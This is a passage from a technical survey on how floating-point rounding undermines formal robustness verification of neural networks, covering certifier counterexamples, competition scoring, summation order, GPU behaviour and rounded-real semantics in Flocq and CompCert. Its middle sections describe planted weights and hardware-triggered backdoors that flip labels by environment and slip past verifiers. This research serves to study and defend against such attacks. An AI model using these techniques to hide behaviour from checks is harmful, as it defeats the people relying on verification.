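Murray's experiments isolate the other error, rounding in the network. They use the robustness certifier that its developers proved correct in Dafny. The certifier computes in exact rational arithmetic and relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the gap between two scores by at most L · d. It declares the network robust at x if the top score exceeds every other score by more than L · ε. L usually overestimates how fast the gap changes, which leaves some room for rounding error, but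 not necessarily enough.

Murray collected 30 counterexamples for each of three ordinary float32 networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR10. In each counterexample, the certifier correctly proved that the exact model was robust, but the float32 network changed its label. These needed tiny values of ε, from about 4 · 10^−8 to 2 · 10^−6. Murray then tried the values used in practice for these models, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, with test images and perturbed images restricted to 8-bit pixel values, and found no counterexamples. The search could have missed some, but the result is plausible because most test images pass the check by a margin far larger than the float32 rounding error.

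Rounding became a problem at these distances once Murray changed the weights. The altered MNIST network adds one million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracts the effect from the scores. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the sums lose much of the detail that distinguishes the classes.

This made the difference between the float32 and exact scores about a million times larger, while test accuracy only fell from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent of those issued. The certifier's constant L did not change, because biases don't affect it.

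Verifier competitions give a rough idea of how many benchmark problems lie close to the threshold. In 2025 the organizers noticed for the first time that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) therefore reports two sets of results, one accepting only exact violations and one allowing a tolerance of 10^−6. With the tolerance, more counterexamples count as valid, and some proofs that had counted as correct become errors.

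NeuralSAT lost 12 of its 1,382 accepted proofs this way, PyRAT 2 of 1,074, CORA 18 of 926, NNV 19 of 747 and SobolBox 382 of 1,122. The winner, α,β-CROWN, lost none of its 1,493. For every tool except SobolBox, a change of one millionth affected at most about 2.5 percent of the accepted proofs. A few benchmarks with unusually tight thresholds could account for most of these cases.

As Ladner and colleagues point out, a tolerance also changes the property being checked. One tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a valid counterexample to the relaxed one. In 2026 the organizers allowed no tolerance on the input and ran every counterexample with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing networks. If the output misses the required violation by at most 10^−4, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts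 against another tool's proof. These rules make the scoring reproducible, but borderline results still depend on the chosen program and hardware.

The number of wrong answers in such competitions is a poor measure of the effect of rounding, because ordinary bugs in verifiers also cause wrong answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a collection of test problems with hidden counterexamples, revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

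### Larger regions, thresholds and exact solvers

Verifying a slightly larger region than the one claimed, such as proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, would have stopped some of the attacks, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing. For instance, the neuron with weights 2^24, 1 and −2^24 and constant inputs has an exact output of 1 however large the region is, so a proof for a larger region is just as easy, and the left-to-right program still returns 0. Jin and colleagues found that even subtracting 0.1 from a certified radius did not always prevent their attack, since the size of the error depends on the data and the model.

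Requiring a minimum margin T comes closer to what is needed because it allows for rounding error. Setting T well above the usual rounding error would probably have protected the networks that Jia and Rinard trained normally.

But no fixed T works for every network. Multiplying the three weights in the example by 1,024 makes the exact output 1,024, which exceeds a threshold of 1,000, but the program still returns 0. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a power of two multiplies the exact gaps and the rounding errors by the same factor, unless the numbers become too large or too small for the format. The labels stay the same, so anyone who controls the weights can pass the threshold without making the network any safer. A useful T must be based on a bound on the particular network's rounding error, and if the verifier also rounds, T must cover that error too.

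A verifier can also avoid rounding by using an exact solver. In 2020 Jia and Rinard doubted that exact MILP solvers would be fast enough for neural networks, and noted that the verifier would also have to construct the MILP exactly. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) has since introduced a mode of the SCIP solver that handles MILPs with rational data without numerical tolerance. To save time, it replaces many exact calculations with floating-point ones that round in a safe direction.

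An exact solver would defeat the attack by Zombori and colleagues, because it would keep the 1 and find the inputs with a different label. Using more digits would not be enough, since an attacker could choose a larger ω. Jia and Rinard's method would still work against an exact solver, because the solver would correctly prove robustness for images with a margin of 10^−7, and the float32 network could still mislabel a nearby image. Murray's counterexamples confirm this for a certifier that is both exact and formally verified.

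The same holds when a proof assistant checks a proof about the exact model in exact arithmetic. The check removes the verifier's error, whether from rounding or a bug, but not the network's rounding error.

To cover both errors, Jia and Rinard recommend verifiers that round conservatively in their own calculations and include the network's possible rounding in their bounds. They also suggest quantized networks, which can avoid the problem by computing with a limited set of values. A general software verifier that supports floating point can check the network's actual code, but Manino and colleagues note that such tools don't scale well to large networks.

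Conservative bounds must account for the rounding of the algorithm that actually runs. A bound for ordinary dot products may not hold for the Winograd algorithm or for hardware with fewer bits, so Jia and Rinard ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

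## One set of weights, many deployed functions

The neuron with weights 2^24, 1 and −2^24 returns 0 or 1 depending on how the program groups its three products. A real network contains a great many longer sums, and its weight file doesn't specify how to group any of them. The weights alone therefore don't determine what the network computes on float32 inputs. Szász and colleagues write the deployed network as

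r(x; θ, E)

where x is the input, θ is the list of weights and biases, and E is the environment, meaning everything else that affects the result. The exact model N needs only x and θ. The function D in the rounding premise is r with θ and E held fixed, so a bound on the difference between D and N may hold in one environment and fail in another.

An environment can also be nondeterministic, for example in which of two threads finishes first. The same x, θ and E then have several possible results, and a guarantee has to cover all of them.

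### What the environment contains

Precision is part of E even when a program declares all its numbers to be float32. Nvidia's matrix units, for instance, accept the TF32 format, which has the exponent range of float32 but only 10 fraction bits, and a library may convert float32 data to it for speed. Partial sums can also have a different precision from their inputs.

Evaluation order, the tree of two-operand additions by which a program computes a sum, has far more possibilities. Swapping the two operands of an addition doesn't change the result, but regrouping can. To count the trees for n terms, start with a tree for n − 1 terms. It contains those n − 1 terms and n − 2 sums, and the new term can pair up with any of these 2n − 3 values. The number of trees is therefore

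1 · 3 · 5 · … · (2n − 3).

That makes 3 trees for three terms, 15 for four and 34,459,425 for ten. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the number has more than 2,000 digits. Many of these trees give the same float32 result, but there are too many to check one by one.

*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) makes the order part of the network's definition. A reduction order is a list o_1, o_2, o_3, … that fixes how to add one term, two terms, three terms and so on. A neuron with d inputs then computes

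Σ(w_1 ⊗ x_1, …, w_d ⊗ x_d; o_d) ⊕ b

where ⊗ and ⊕ are multiplication and addition with rounding, and Σ adds the products in the order o_d. Under this definition, changing the list gives a different network with the same weights.

The formula rounds every product before adding it, but many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction that computes a · b + c and rounds only the final result. Suppose a neuron has one input, the input and weight are both 1 + 2^−12, and the bias is −(1 + 2^−11). The exact product is 1 + 2^−11 + 2^−24, which lies halfway between two float32 numbers. If the program rounds the product, it gets 1 + 2^−11, and the neuron returns 0. With a fused multiply-add, the neuron returns 2^−24, which is the exact answer. The neuron does only one addition, so the order of addition cannot cause the difference.

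Compilers can introduce fused multiply-adds, and they can regroup sums if the user turns on an option such as "fast math". *BMOA* (2026) reports a test of 63 combinations of small programs and compiler settings. The output changed in 20 of them: 9 with fast math, 8 with regrouping alone and 3 with fused multiply-adds. All three changes from fused multiply-adds brought the result closer to a more precise reference value, while fast math and regrouping moved some results closer and others farther away. Because the inputs were chosen to be sensitive to rounding, these counts don't show how often the output of ordinary programs changes.

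For large sums, most programs call a library. BLAS, the standard interface for such libraries, allows any algorithm whose results are "close enough to the usual algorithms". Libraries use this freedom to split matrices into blocks that fit in a processor's fast memory, and the block size affects the order of the additions.

The processor can also change a neuron's output. Suppose the neuron with weights 2^24, 1 and −2^24 has a fourth input with weight 0, so its products are 2^24, 1, −2^24 and 0. A simple loop adds them from left to right and returns 0. A processor that handles two numbers at a time may keep two running sums, one for the first and third products and one for the second and fourth. These sums are 0 and 1, so the neuron returns 1.

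GPUs split a sum among many threads. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how each thread adds up its own share, threads in a group combine their partial sums, and a last step combines the groups' results. The number of threads, the size of each share and the number of groups all affect the summation tree. Some GPU programs instead let each thread add its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on the GPU's scheduler and can differ between runs (*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, 2026).

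Many GPUs also have special units for multiplying matrices, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. A single instruction multiplies several pairs of numbers and adds all the products to a running total. Software can't change how the instruction does this arithmetic. Nvidia doesn't fully document it, so researchers have worked it out from tests.

According to *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), tensor cores don't normalize intermediate sums, meaning they don't return each one to the usual form with a leading 1 before adding the next term. Their arithmetic therefore isn't a chain of standard float additions. The automated prover used in that work had only standard float operations, which always normalize, so modelling the hardware required a new kind of addition. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs the arithmetic of one GPU generation, Ampere, for 16-bit inputs. The tensor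 core shifts the products to a common exponent, cuts off the bits that no longer fit, adds the products in groups, and normalizes only at the end. Yang and colleagues use a simpler model for newer GPUs, in which the instruction adds the products and the running total exactly, then rounds once. All their measurements agreed with this model.

A proof assistant's definition of the network in terms of IEEE 754 additions may match none of the results a tensor core can produce, regardless of the order of the additions.

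### Measured differences between machines

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran trained image classifiers on 75 platforms, 64 with only a CPU and 11 with a GPU. The same model and input produced up to 26 different output vectors. Every platform used the same version of TensorFlow and its supporting libraries, so a comparison across versions might have found more.

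Repeated runs on the same CPU platform always gave identical outputs. Differences between CPUs came mostly from how many numbers one instruction can process at a time. On machines with two cores, nine processor types fell into five groups, with identical outputs within each group. With 16 or more cores there were only three groups, because each core's share of the work was too small for the widest instructions. Intel's Ice Lake processors, for example, produced different outputs from the older Skylake processors on two cores but the same outputs on four, so the number of cores is part of E.

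GPUs were less predictable, and 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same GPU. The cause was the choice of convolution algorithm. Just before the first image, TensorFlow times each available algorithm once and picks the fastest, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change its choice. In 33 separate sessions on the same image, a P100 GPU used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different results. Jia and Rinard attacked five convolution algorithms separately, but a user of such a system may not know which one is running.

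Across a set of CPU platforms, one classifier gave nine different results in float32, four after conversion to 64-bit floats, and three after conversion to 16-bit floats. The 16-bit conversion reduced the variation because coarser rounding hides some small differences, but which platforms then agreed seemed haphazard.

Most of these differences are tiny. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors label a picture "shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor does so with 0.98742346. For another picture, the Intel processors return "shirt" with 0.50000011, while the AMD processor returns "coat" with 0.49999996. Such pictures are rare unless somebody searches for them. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes the same pattern for medical images. A numerical difference is harmless if the margin is large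 and becomes visible when it changes the leading answer.

Different GPUs can give different results for even a very simple sum. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used matrix multiplication to add up the squares of the entries in a 100 by 100 table with 0.01 in every cell. If every entry were exactly 0.01, the sum would be 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 1 − 2^−24 (about 0.99999994) and an H100 returned 1 − 2^−20 (about 0.99999905). The float32 number nearest to 0.01 is slightly too small, so the exact sum for the stored numbers is about 0.99999996. The A100 returned the closest float32 number to that sum, and the H100's result was 15 float32 steps lower.

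The effect is clearer in large language models because they generate text one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Each token is part of the input for the next, so if rounding changes one token, everything after it can change. Servers also process several users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU programs split up sums differently depending on input size, so the reply to one user can depend on how many others are using the server.

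*The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarizes research by He and Thinking Machines Lab that attributes such variation in common language models to changes in input shape, rather than to the random timing of GPU threads, which people often blame. The individual GPU programs often return the same bits every time for an input of a given shape, but the shape changes with the batch. Most servers are not batch-invariant, which means the other requests in a batch can affect a user's result.

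The consequences can be large at low precision. Yang and colleagues cite measurements of a model with seven billion parameters, in which changing the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points and the length of some answers by thousands of tokens. That model used bfloat16, which has only 8 bits of precision, and float32 would normally produce much smaller differences. *Ekka* (2026) reports on 70 known problems in which software for running language models gave bad output without an error message. About 19 percent came purely from floating-point precision, with no mistake in the program's logic. The differences are also systematic enough that *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the system running a model from the model's output.

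### Soundness for the exact model and for the program

Theoretical soundness concerns the exact model N, and practical soundness concerns r. A verifier is practically sound for the environment E if, whenever it declares that a network has property P on a region R, every possible value of r(x; θ, E) has P for every float32 input x in R.

Neither kind of soundness implies the other. A verifier that reports a positive output for the neuron with weights 2^24, 1 and −2^24 is correct for the exact model but wrong for the left-to-right program, which outputs zero. Another verifier that simulates the program and reports zero is wrong for the exact model.

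Many verifiers that compute in floating point use interval arithmetic, or a refinement of it, to be theoretically sound. They keep a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. To add the intervals [a, b] and [c, d], they round a + c down and b + d up.

Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting interval always contains the exact value. The exact sum of a number in [a, b] and a number in [c, d] lies between a + c and b + d, and the rounding can only widen the interval. This holds at every step, so the verifier may add the terms in any order.

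They also prove that the interval contains the program's result if the verifier follows the program's order and precision. The proof uses the fact that rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Let p and q be the program's values, with p in [a, b] and q in [c, d]. Since p + q is at least a + c, the program's rounded sum is at least a + c rounded down. Similarly, it is at most b + d rounded up, so it lies in the new interval. The same argument applies to the next addition.

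If the orders differ, the interval can miss the program's result. In *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026), a presentation of this research, the example is the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The same thing happens in float32 with 2^24:

| Order | Float32 result | Exact result | Float32 interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2^24 + 1) + 1 | 2^24 | 2^24 + 2 | [2^24, 2^24 + 4] |
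| (1 + 2^24) + 1 | 2^24 | 2^24 + 2 | [2^24, 2^24 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^24 | 2^24 + 2 | 2^24 + 2 | [2^24 + 2, 2^24 + 2] |

A verifier that adds the two 1s first never rounds, so its interval contains only 2^24 + 2, which is the correct sum in the exact model. A program that starts with 2^24 and adds the 1s one at a time loses both to rounding and returns 2^24, which lies outside that interval.

A difference in precision has the same effect. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right, float32 intervals give [0, 2], which contains both the exact value 1 and the float32 result 0. With 64-bit intervals, every step is exact and the verifier gets [1, 1], which is a tighter bound on the exact value but excludes the float32 result.

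Szász and colleagues therefore argue that verification in full precision would not solve the problem. A verifier with no rounding error would still compute [1, 1] here.

### Networks that depend on their environment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depends on a sum like 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 1 in some environments and 0 in others. The network classifies digits normally for one value and gives wrong labels for the other. The sum's value depends on precision in some of the altered networks and on the order of the additions in others.

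With the same weights and images, accuracy was 98.11 percent in one environment and 0.11 percent in another. Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10 percent of the time, so 0.11 percent means the hidden part of the network was overriding nearly every correct answer.

Szász and colleagues found that none of the verifiers they tested was practically sound, including the four that had detected the network by Zombori and colleagues. In the new networks, exact arithmetic produces the harmless behaviour, and a verifier's bounds can contain the exact value but not the value that the deployed program computes.

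This attack requires someone to plant the weights, and Szász and colleagues acknowledge that the planted weights are obvious to anyone who looks for them. A user who trained the network, or who checks it for values like 2^24, arguably has little to fear from this attack.

The second of those precautions is weaker than it seems. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues manipulated three standard image classifiers, without adding any enormous weights, so that the label of a chosen image depends on which of two Nvidia GPUs runs the network. In float32 this worked in at least about 94 percent of attempts, except for one pair of platforms that gave identical results on one classifier. The manipulated networks kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the change. A single step of extra training on clean data removed most of these backdoors,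 reducing the success rate to below 6 percent for all three classifiers.

Training the network oneself rules out planted weights, but someone who can choose the inputs doesn't need them. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for images that the same ordinarily trained float32 network labels differently with different BLAS libraries. The search allows only valid 8-bit images, which makes it harder because a pixel can't be adjusted by a millionth.

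They compared six libraries in pairs. For a CIFAR10 classifier, 9 to 18 percent of their searches succeeded when both libraries ran on a CPU, and 95 or 96 percent succeeded when one was cuBLAS, Nvidia's GPU library. For a larger network trained on ImageNet, the rates were 27 to 44 percent for pairs of CPU libraries and 100 percent for pairs with cuBLAS. The researchers attribute the higher rates with cuBLAS to convolutions, which PyTorch appears to compute in the same way for all the CPU libraries but differently on the GPU.

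Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues showed in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) that the order of additions on a GPU can by itself cause a network to mislabel an unmodified input, especially one near the boundary between two classes. The order varied between GPU types when other programs were running at the same time, and also when users shared the hardware through virtualization. Someone who controls the other programs can therefore influence the result. The researchers estimate that standard robustness tests, which ignore these effects, can overstate robustness by up to 4.6 percent.

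The objection about malicious suppliers is still a good one for claims about average accuracy on ordinary images, because label changes are rare there and a developer can measure accuracy on the machine that will run the network. It is much less convincing for a robustness proof, which covers every input in a region and is meant largely to rule out inputs chosen by an adversary.

When two libraries classify an image differently and nobody has tampered with the network, the top scores are nearly tied. Requiring a minimum margin between them therefore helps, as it does against Jia and Rinard's attack, but it doesn't help against planted weights.

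### Verifying for a known environment

Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the environment, because covering every possibility would take too much computation. A deterministic environment is much easier to handle because the verifier can follow the program's tree of additions, with the same precision and rounding rules. Its intervals are then certain to contain the program's result.

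Getting identical results every time requires fixing the summation tree. Libraries offer deterministic modes, but these work only under certain conditions. According to Yang and colleagues, Intel's oneMKL library returns identical bits only if the program, the type of instructions and the number of threads stay the same. PyTorch limits its guarantee to one release on one platform. Even a GPU driver update can change the results, because the driver sometimes translates the program into machine code when the program loads.

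Fixing the order also slows computation. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which matrix multiplication became about 20 percent slower. Their own compiler always uses a balanced tree, adding the terms in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. In 19 of 27 tests, its GPU programs took at most about 10 percent longer than versions with an unrestricted order. Yang and colleagues also describe DeepSeek-V4, a large language model whose developers made the whole training system deterministic and batch-invariant. The developers replaced cuBLAS with their own library and added partial results in a fixed order.

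Verifying a program requires knowing which order it uses, even if its results are repeatable. *CertiSum* (2026) notes that two systems can each use a fixed order and still disagree. The order inside a commercial library such as cuBLAS isn't public. Yang and colleagues reconstructed it from experiments for several 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Their replacement matched cuBLAS in every bit on three GPU types, except in cases affected by a cuBLAS bug they discovered. They also built a checker that can prove that two compiled GPU programs always return the same bits. Tools like these could provide the exact tree to a verifier, although the reconstruction doesn't cover float32 inputs.

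Another option is to make the order of addition irrelevant. *CertiSum* describes exact accumulation, which means adding all the terms without rounding, then rounding once at the end. Every order then gives the same result, provided the terms and the final rounding rule are the same. Yang and colleagues say that the running total needs 2,098 bits for sums of 64-bit floats and that such methods take several times as much work. Integer arithmetic also makes the order irrelevant, with much less overhead, as long as the sums don't overflow.

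A verifier can also allow for all orders by adding a bound on the rounding error that holds for any of them. Murray extends the Lipschitz certifier this way, so its guarantee covers the float program. A method presented at APSEC (2024), a software engineering conference, represents the network's float operations by intervals of real numbers that allow for rounding. Szász and colleagues did not test this method.

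Szász and colleagues proposed no practically sound verifier in 2025, but Szász announced two in the February 2026 presentation, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, along with an algorithm designed for sums whose order affects the result. According to the presentation, they are the only verifiers able to bound the behaviour of the altered networks. It gives no measurements and lists the work as in preparation for publication. No paper about either verifier appears to have come out by early December 2026, so it isn't yet possible to judge how tight their bounds are or how large a network they can handle.

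In a proof assistant, the theorem has to include the execution environment. *Floating Point Semantics*, part of the documentation for George and colleagues' Lean library TorchLean, treats float32 as "a family of related meanings". A theorem about a float32 sum must specify the definition of the numbers, the tree of additions, and the conditions that keep every intermediate result finite. Lean can check such a theorem completely, but whether a particular GPU follows the same tree remains an assumption, which TorchLean requires the user to state by name.

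## Defining float arithmetic as rounding on the real numbers

A theorem about a float32 program needs a definition of float32 addition inside the proof assistant. Rounded-real semantics, a common choice, defines each float operation as the exact operation on real numbers followed by a rounding function. The results are still real numbers, so a proof can use any existing theorem about the reals.

The best-known library of this kind is Flocq, short for "Floats for Coq". Boldo and Melquiond introduced it in *Flocq* (2011) to unify several existing Coq formalizations of floating-point arithmetic, each suited to different work. Their 2017 book, *Computer Arithmetic and Formal Proofs*, uses it to verify a range of numerical algorithms. Coq became Rocq in 2025, and Flocq is still active, with a release in February 2026. Such libraries are still rare. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age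 of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) found that only 19 of 593 released packages for Coq and Rocq were about numerical methods, and most of those 19 were for floating-point or interval arithmetic.

### A format as a set of real numbers

Flocq starts from a set of real numbers instead of bit patterns. Every number in the set has the form m · 2^c, where m is an integer and c depends on the number's size. To find c for a nonzero real x, take the integer e with

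2^(e−1) ≤ |x| < 2^e

and apply an exponent function φ, which turns integers into integers. Then c = φ(e), and x belongs to the format if x · 2^(−c) is an integer. Zero always belongs. Flocq also allows other bases, such as 10.

The function φ sets the spacing between neighbouring numbers, separately for each interval between powers of two. Flocq has names for three common choices:

| Name | φ(e) | Resulting format |
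|---|---|---|
| FIX | e_min | fixed point, with the same spacing everywhere |
| FLX | e − P | P bits of precision, with no smallest number |
| FLT | max(e − P, e_min) | P bits of precision, with subnormal numbers |

Float32 is the FLT format with P = 24 and e_min = −149. Rocq's *Library Corelib.Floats.SpecFloat* calculates the least exponent as 3 − 128 − 24 = −149, where 2^128 is the smallest power of two too large for the format.

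Between 2^24 and 2^25, for example, e is 25 and φ(e) is 1, so the only floats are the even integers. Below 2^−126, e − 24 is less than −149, so the maximum in φ keeps the spacing at 2^−149. The same definition therefore covers subnormal numbers.

This set has no largest number. It contains 2^200, which float32 doesn't, and Flocq deals with overflow separately.

Not every φ gives a usable format. Rounding a number just below 2^e can give 2^e, where the next interval begins, so the next interval's grid must contain 2^e. Users must prove conditions like this once for each φ, and Flocq's general theorems then apply to the format.

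### Rounding and arithmetic

The rounding function R takes any real number to a number in the format. For nonzero x, with c found as above,

R(x) = rnd(x · 2^(−c)) · 2^c,

and R(0) = 0. The function rnd turns a real number into an integer. If it picks the nearest integer and breaks ties towards the even one, R is the default rounding of IEEE 754. If it always rounds down to an integer, R rounds down too. Boldo and Melquiond (2015), in *Compute.v*, an example file that comes with Flocq, leave both φ and rnd as parameters, so that one proof covers many formats and rounding rules.

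Flocq requires that rnd never reverse the order of two numbers and that it leave integers unchanged. As a result, if x ≤ y, then R(x) ≤ R(y), and if x is already in the format, then R(x) = x. Proofs use both properties of R constantly.

Float addition is now R(x + y), and float multiplication is R(xy). A fused multiply-add is R(xy + z), with a single rounding. A neuron that adds three products from left to right computes

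R(R(R(w_1x_1) + R(w_2x_2)) + R(w_3x_3)).

The nesting shows the order of evaluation, so regrouping the sum gives a different formula. For hardware that adds several products exactly and rounds once, a single R goes around the whole sum.

For the neuron with weights 2^24, 1 and −2^24 and all inputs equal to 1, the products are in the format and don't change. The first addition goes as follows:

- The exact sum x = 2^24 + 1 lies between 2^24 and 2^25, so e = 25 and c = 1.
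- Scaling gives x · 2^−1 = 8,388,608.5.
- This is a tie, and the even integer is 8,388,608.
- Multiplying by 2 gives R(x) = 2^24.

The second addition is R(2^24 − 2^24) = R(0) = 0, so the program's answer is now a theorem about real numbers.

### The relative error theorem

For rounding to nearest in float32, every real x satisfies

|R(x) − x| ≤ 2^(c−1),

which is half the spacing around x. If |x| ≥ 2^−126, then also

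|R(x) − x| ≤ 2^−24 · |x|.

*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), a Lean library whose rounding theory follows Flocq's, gives a short proof that rounding a real number x in the normal range to the nearest float32 value causes a relative error of at most 2^−24. Rounding the scaled number to the nearest integer changes it by at most 1/2, so after multiplying by 2^c, the error is at most half the spacing, or 2^(c−1). In the normal range, c = e − 24 and |x| is at least 2^(e−1), so the relative error is at most 2^(e−25) / 2^(e−1) = 2^−24.

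In calculations, people usually write this as R(x) = x(1 + δ) with |δ| ≤ 2^−24. The condition on x is necessary because the spacing stops shrinking below 2^−126. For example, 2^−150 lies halfway between 0 and 2^−149 and rounds to 0, a relative error of 100 percent. A formula that covers these cases too is

R(x) = x(1 + δ) + η, with |η| ≤ 2^−150.

A program that calculates such a bound must also account for rounding in that calculation. *Computing a correct and tight rounding error bound using rounding-to-nearest* gives an algorithm that does this without switching rounding modes, along with a Coq proof.

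Addition never needs the extra term η. Every float32 number is a multiple of 2^−149, so the exact sum of two of them is too. If that sum is smaller than 2^−126 in magnitude, it is in the format and R returns it unchanged. In a neuron, only the multiplications can lose accuracy to underflow. For instance, 2^−100 times 2^−100 is 2^−200, which rounds to 0.

A similar argument helps to prove Sterbenz's lemma, which states that subtracting one positive float from another is exact if neither is more than twice the other. The FloatLib paper points out that the lemma fails if the hardware replaces subnormal results with zero. The exemption for addition also fails in that case, so a proof that uses either fact depends on this processor setting.

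After n successive roundings, a result can carry a factor (1 + δ_1)(1 + δ_2)…(1 + δ_n), which expands into many tiny cross terms. *Mechanizing Olver's Error Arithmetic* (2025) uses Rocq to formalize an alternative called relative precision, which measures the distance between the logarithms of two numbers. Each rounding then multiplies the result by e^δ, so the bounds for successive roundings add up. It also proves how this model relates to the usual one in Flocq.

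### Infinities, NaN and the correctness theorem

Flocq has a second layer for the numbers that IEEE 754 describes. Its type of binary floats takes two parameters, the precision and the exponent where overflow begins, which are 24 and 128 for float32. A value of this type is one of four things:

- a zero with a sign
- an infinity with a sign
- a NaN with a sign and a payload, which is the content of its fraction bits
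- a finite nonzero number with a sign, an integer m and an exponent, along with a proof that they fit the format.

The exponent of a finite number can be at most 128 − 24 = 104, so this layer does have a largest number.

The function B2R, which plays the role of val in the exact model, gives the real value of a binary float. It must return a real number for every input, so it returns 0 for infinities and NaN. The statement val(y) < 1 is therefore true when y is NaN, and proving it doesn't show that y is finite. Theorems about val usually state finiteness separately for this reason.

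The correctness theorem for addition connects the two layers. Let x and y be finite float32 numbers, and let s = R(val(x) + val(y)) be the rounded real sum. If |s| < 2^128, then the float sum of x and y is finite and

val(x ⊕ y) = s.

The theorem also gives the sign of the result, which matters when s is 0. If |s| is 2^128 or more, the float sum is the overflow result, which is an infinity when rounding to nearest. Multiplication has a theorem of the same form, and so does division by a nonzero number.

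Whether a sum overflows depends on its rounded value. The largest finite float32 number is M = 2^128 − 2^104. Adding 2^102 to M gives a sum that rounds back down to M, so it does not overflow. Adding 2^103 gives a tie, which rounds up to 2^128, so the float sum is +∞.

Applying the theorem to a neuron requires proving that no step overflows. Bounds on the weights and inputs are usually enough. With 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights between −10 and 10, no partial sum can be much larger than 7,840 in absolute value, while overflow starts at about 3.4 · 10^38.

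FloatLib's version of the theorem instead assumes that the float result is finite, which a program can check as it runs. One check per neuron covers the whole sum, because adding more terms can't make an infinite or NaN partial sum finite again. The check has to come before ReLU, since max(0, −∞) = 0 would hide an overflow.

### CompCert and VCFloat

CompCert is a C compiler with a Rocq proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. *Verified Compilation of Floating-Point Computations* describes how CompCert's developers extended Flocq to include floats in this proof. This made CompCert the first compiler formally proved to preserve the meaning of floating-point programs. Its *Module Floats* defines float32 as Flocq's type with precision 24, and float32 arithmetic as Flocq's arithmetic with ties-to-even rounding.

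The module also lists the only facts about floats that the compiler proof uses. For 64-bit floats, one is that x + x equals 2x, and another is that dividing by y gives the same result as multiplying by 1/y if the format can represent 1/y exactly. No such theorem could justify the compiler regrouping a sum, because regrouping can change the result.

Even x + y = y + x is guaranteed only when at least one of x and y is not NaN. IEEE 754 doesn't fully specify the sign and payload of a NaN result, so processors differ. For a fused multiply-add, x86 processors check the first operand of xy + z for a NaN first, while ARM processors check z first. CompCert defines NaN results separately for each processor family. The exact bits of a NaN therefore depend on the environment, as does the order of additions.

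Some of CompCert's proofs need both of Flocq's layers. To convert a 32-bit unsigned integer n to a 64-bit float, the version for PowerPC processors puts a fixed 32-bit pattern in front of n and reads all 64 bits as a float, whose value is 2^52 + n. Subtracting 2^52 then gives n without rounding, because a 64-bit float can represent every 32-bit unsigned integer exactly. The proof uses the bit layout to find the value of the combined pattern, and the rounding theorems to show that the subtraction is exact.

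The compiler proof does not depend on how accurate a program is. *A Unified Coq Framework for Verifying C Programs with Floating-Point Computations* (Ramananandro, Mountcastle and colleagues, 2016) combines CompCert's definition of C with Flocq to prove accuracy as well. Its tool, VCFloat, turns a C expression into a formula over the reals with error terms like δ and η, and proves that the formula is correct as long as nothing overflows. VCFloat omits the error term when an operation is exact, such as a subtraction covered by Sterbenz's lemma or multiplication by a power of two in the normal range.

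The VCFloat paper applies the tool to a C program that forms radar images, and proves a bound on the total noise from rounding and from the program's approximate sine and square root. The final theorem is about the C program itself.

In principle, the same could work for a neural network. If the network is written as ordinary C loops and compiled with CompCert, a Flocq theorem about the source code also holds for the machine code, which keeps the additions in the same order. But CompCert produces code for CPUs, and its proof does not cover the GPU libraries that run most large networks.

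### What the real numbers make easy and what they leave out

Many facts about float programs have very short proofs in this semantics. For example, ReLU returns either 0 or its input, and both are in the format, so it never adds a rounding error.

Robustness properties often compare two scores a and b, and a program might do this by checking the sign of their rounded difference. Suppose a > b. The exact difference is a positive multiple of 2^−149, so it is at least 2^−149. Float32 represents 2^−149 exactly and rounding never reverses order, so R(a − b) is also at least 2^−149. The sign is therefore always right, even if the rounded difference is inaccurate. The interval argument of Szász and colleagues also relies on the fact that rounding never reverses order.

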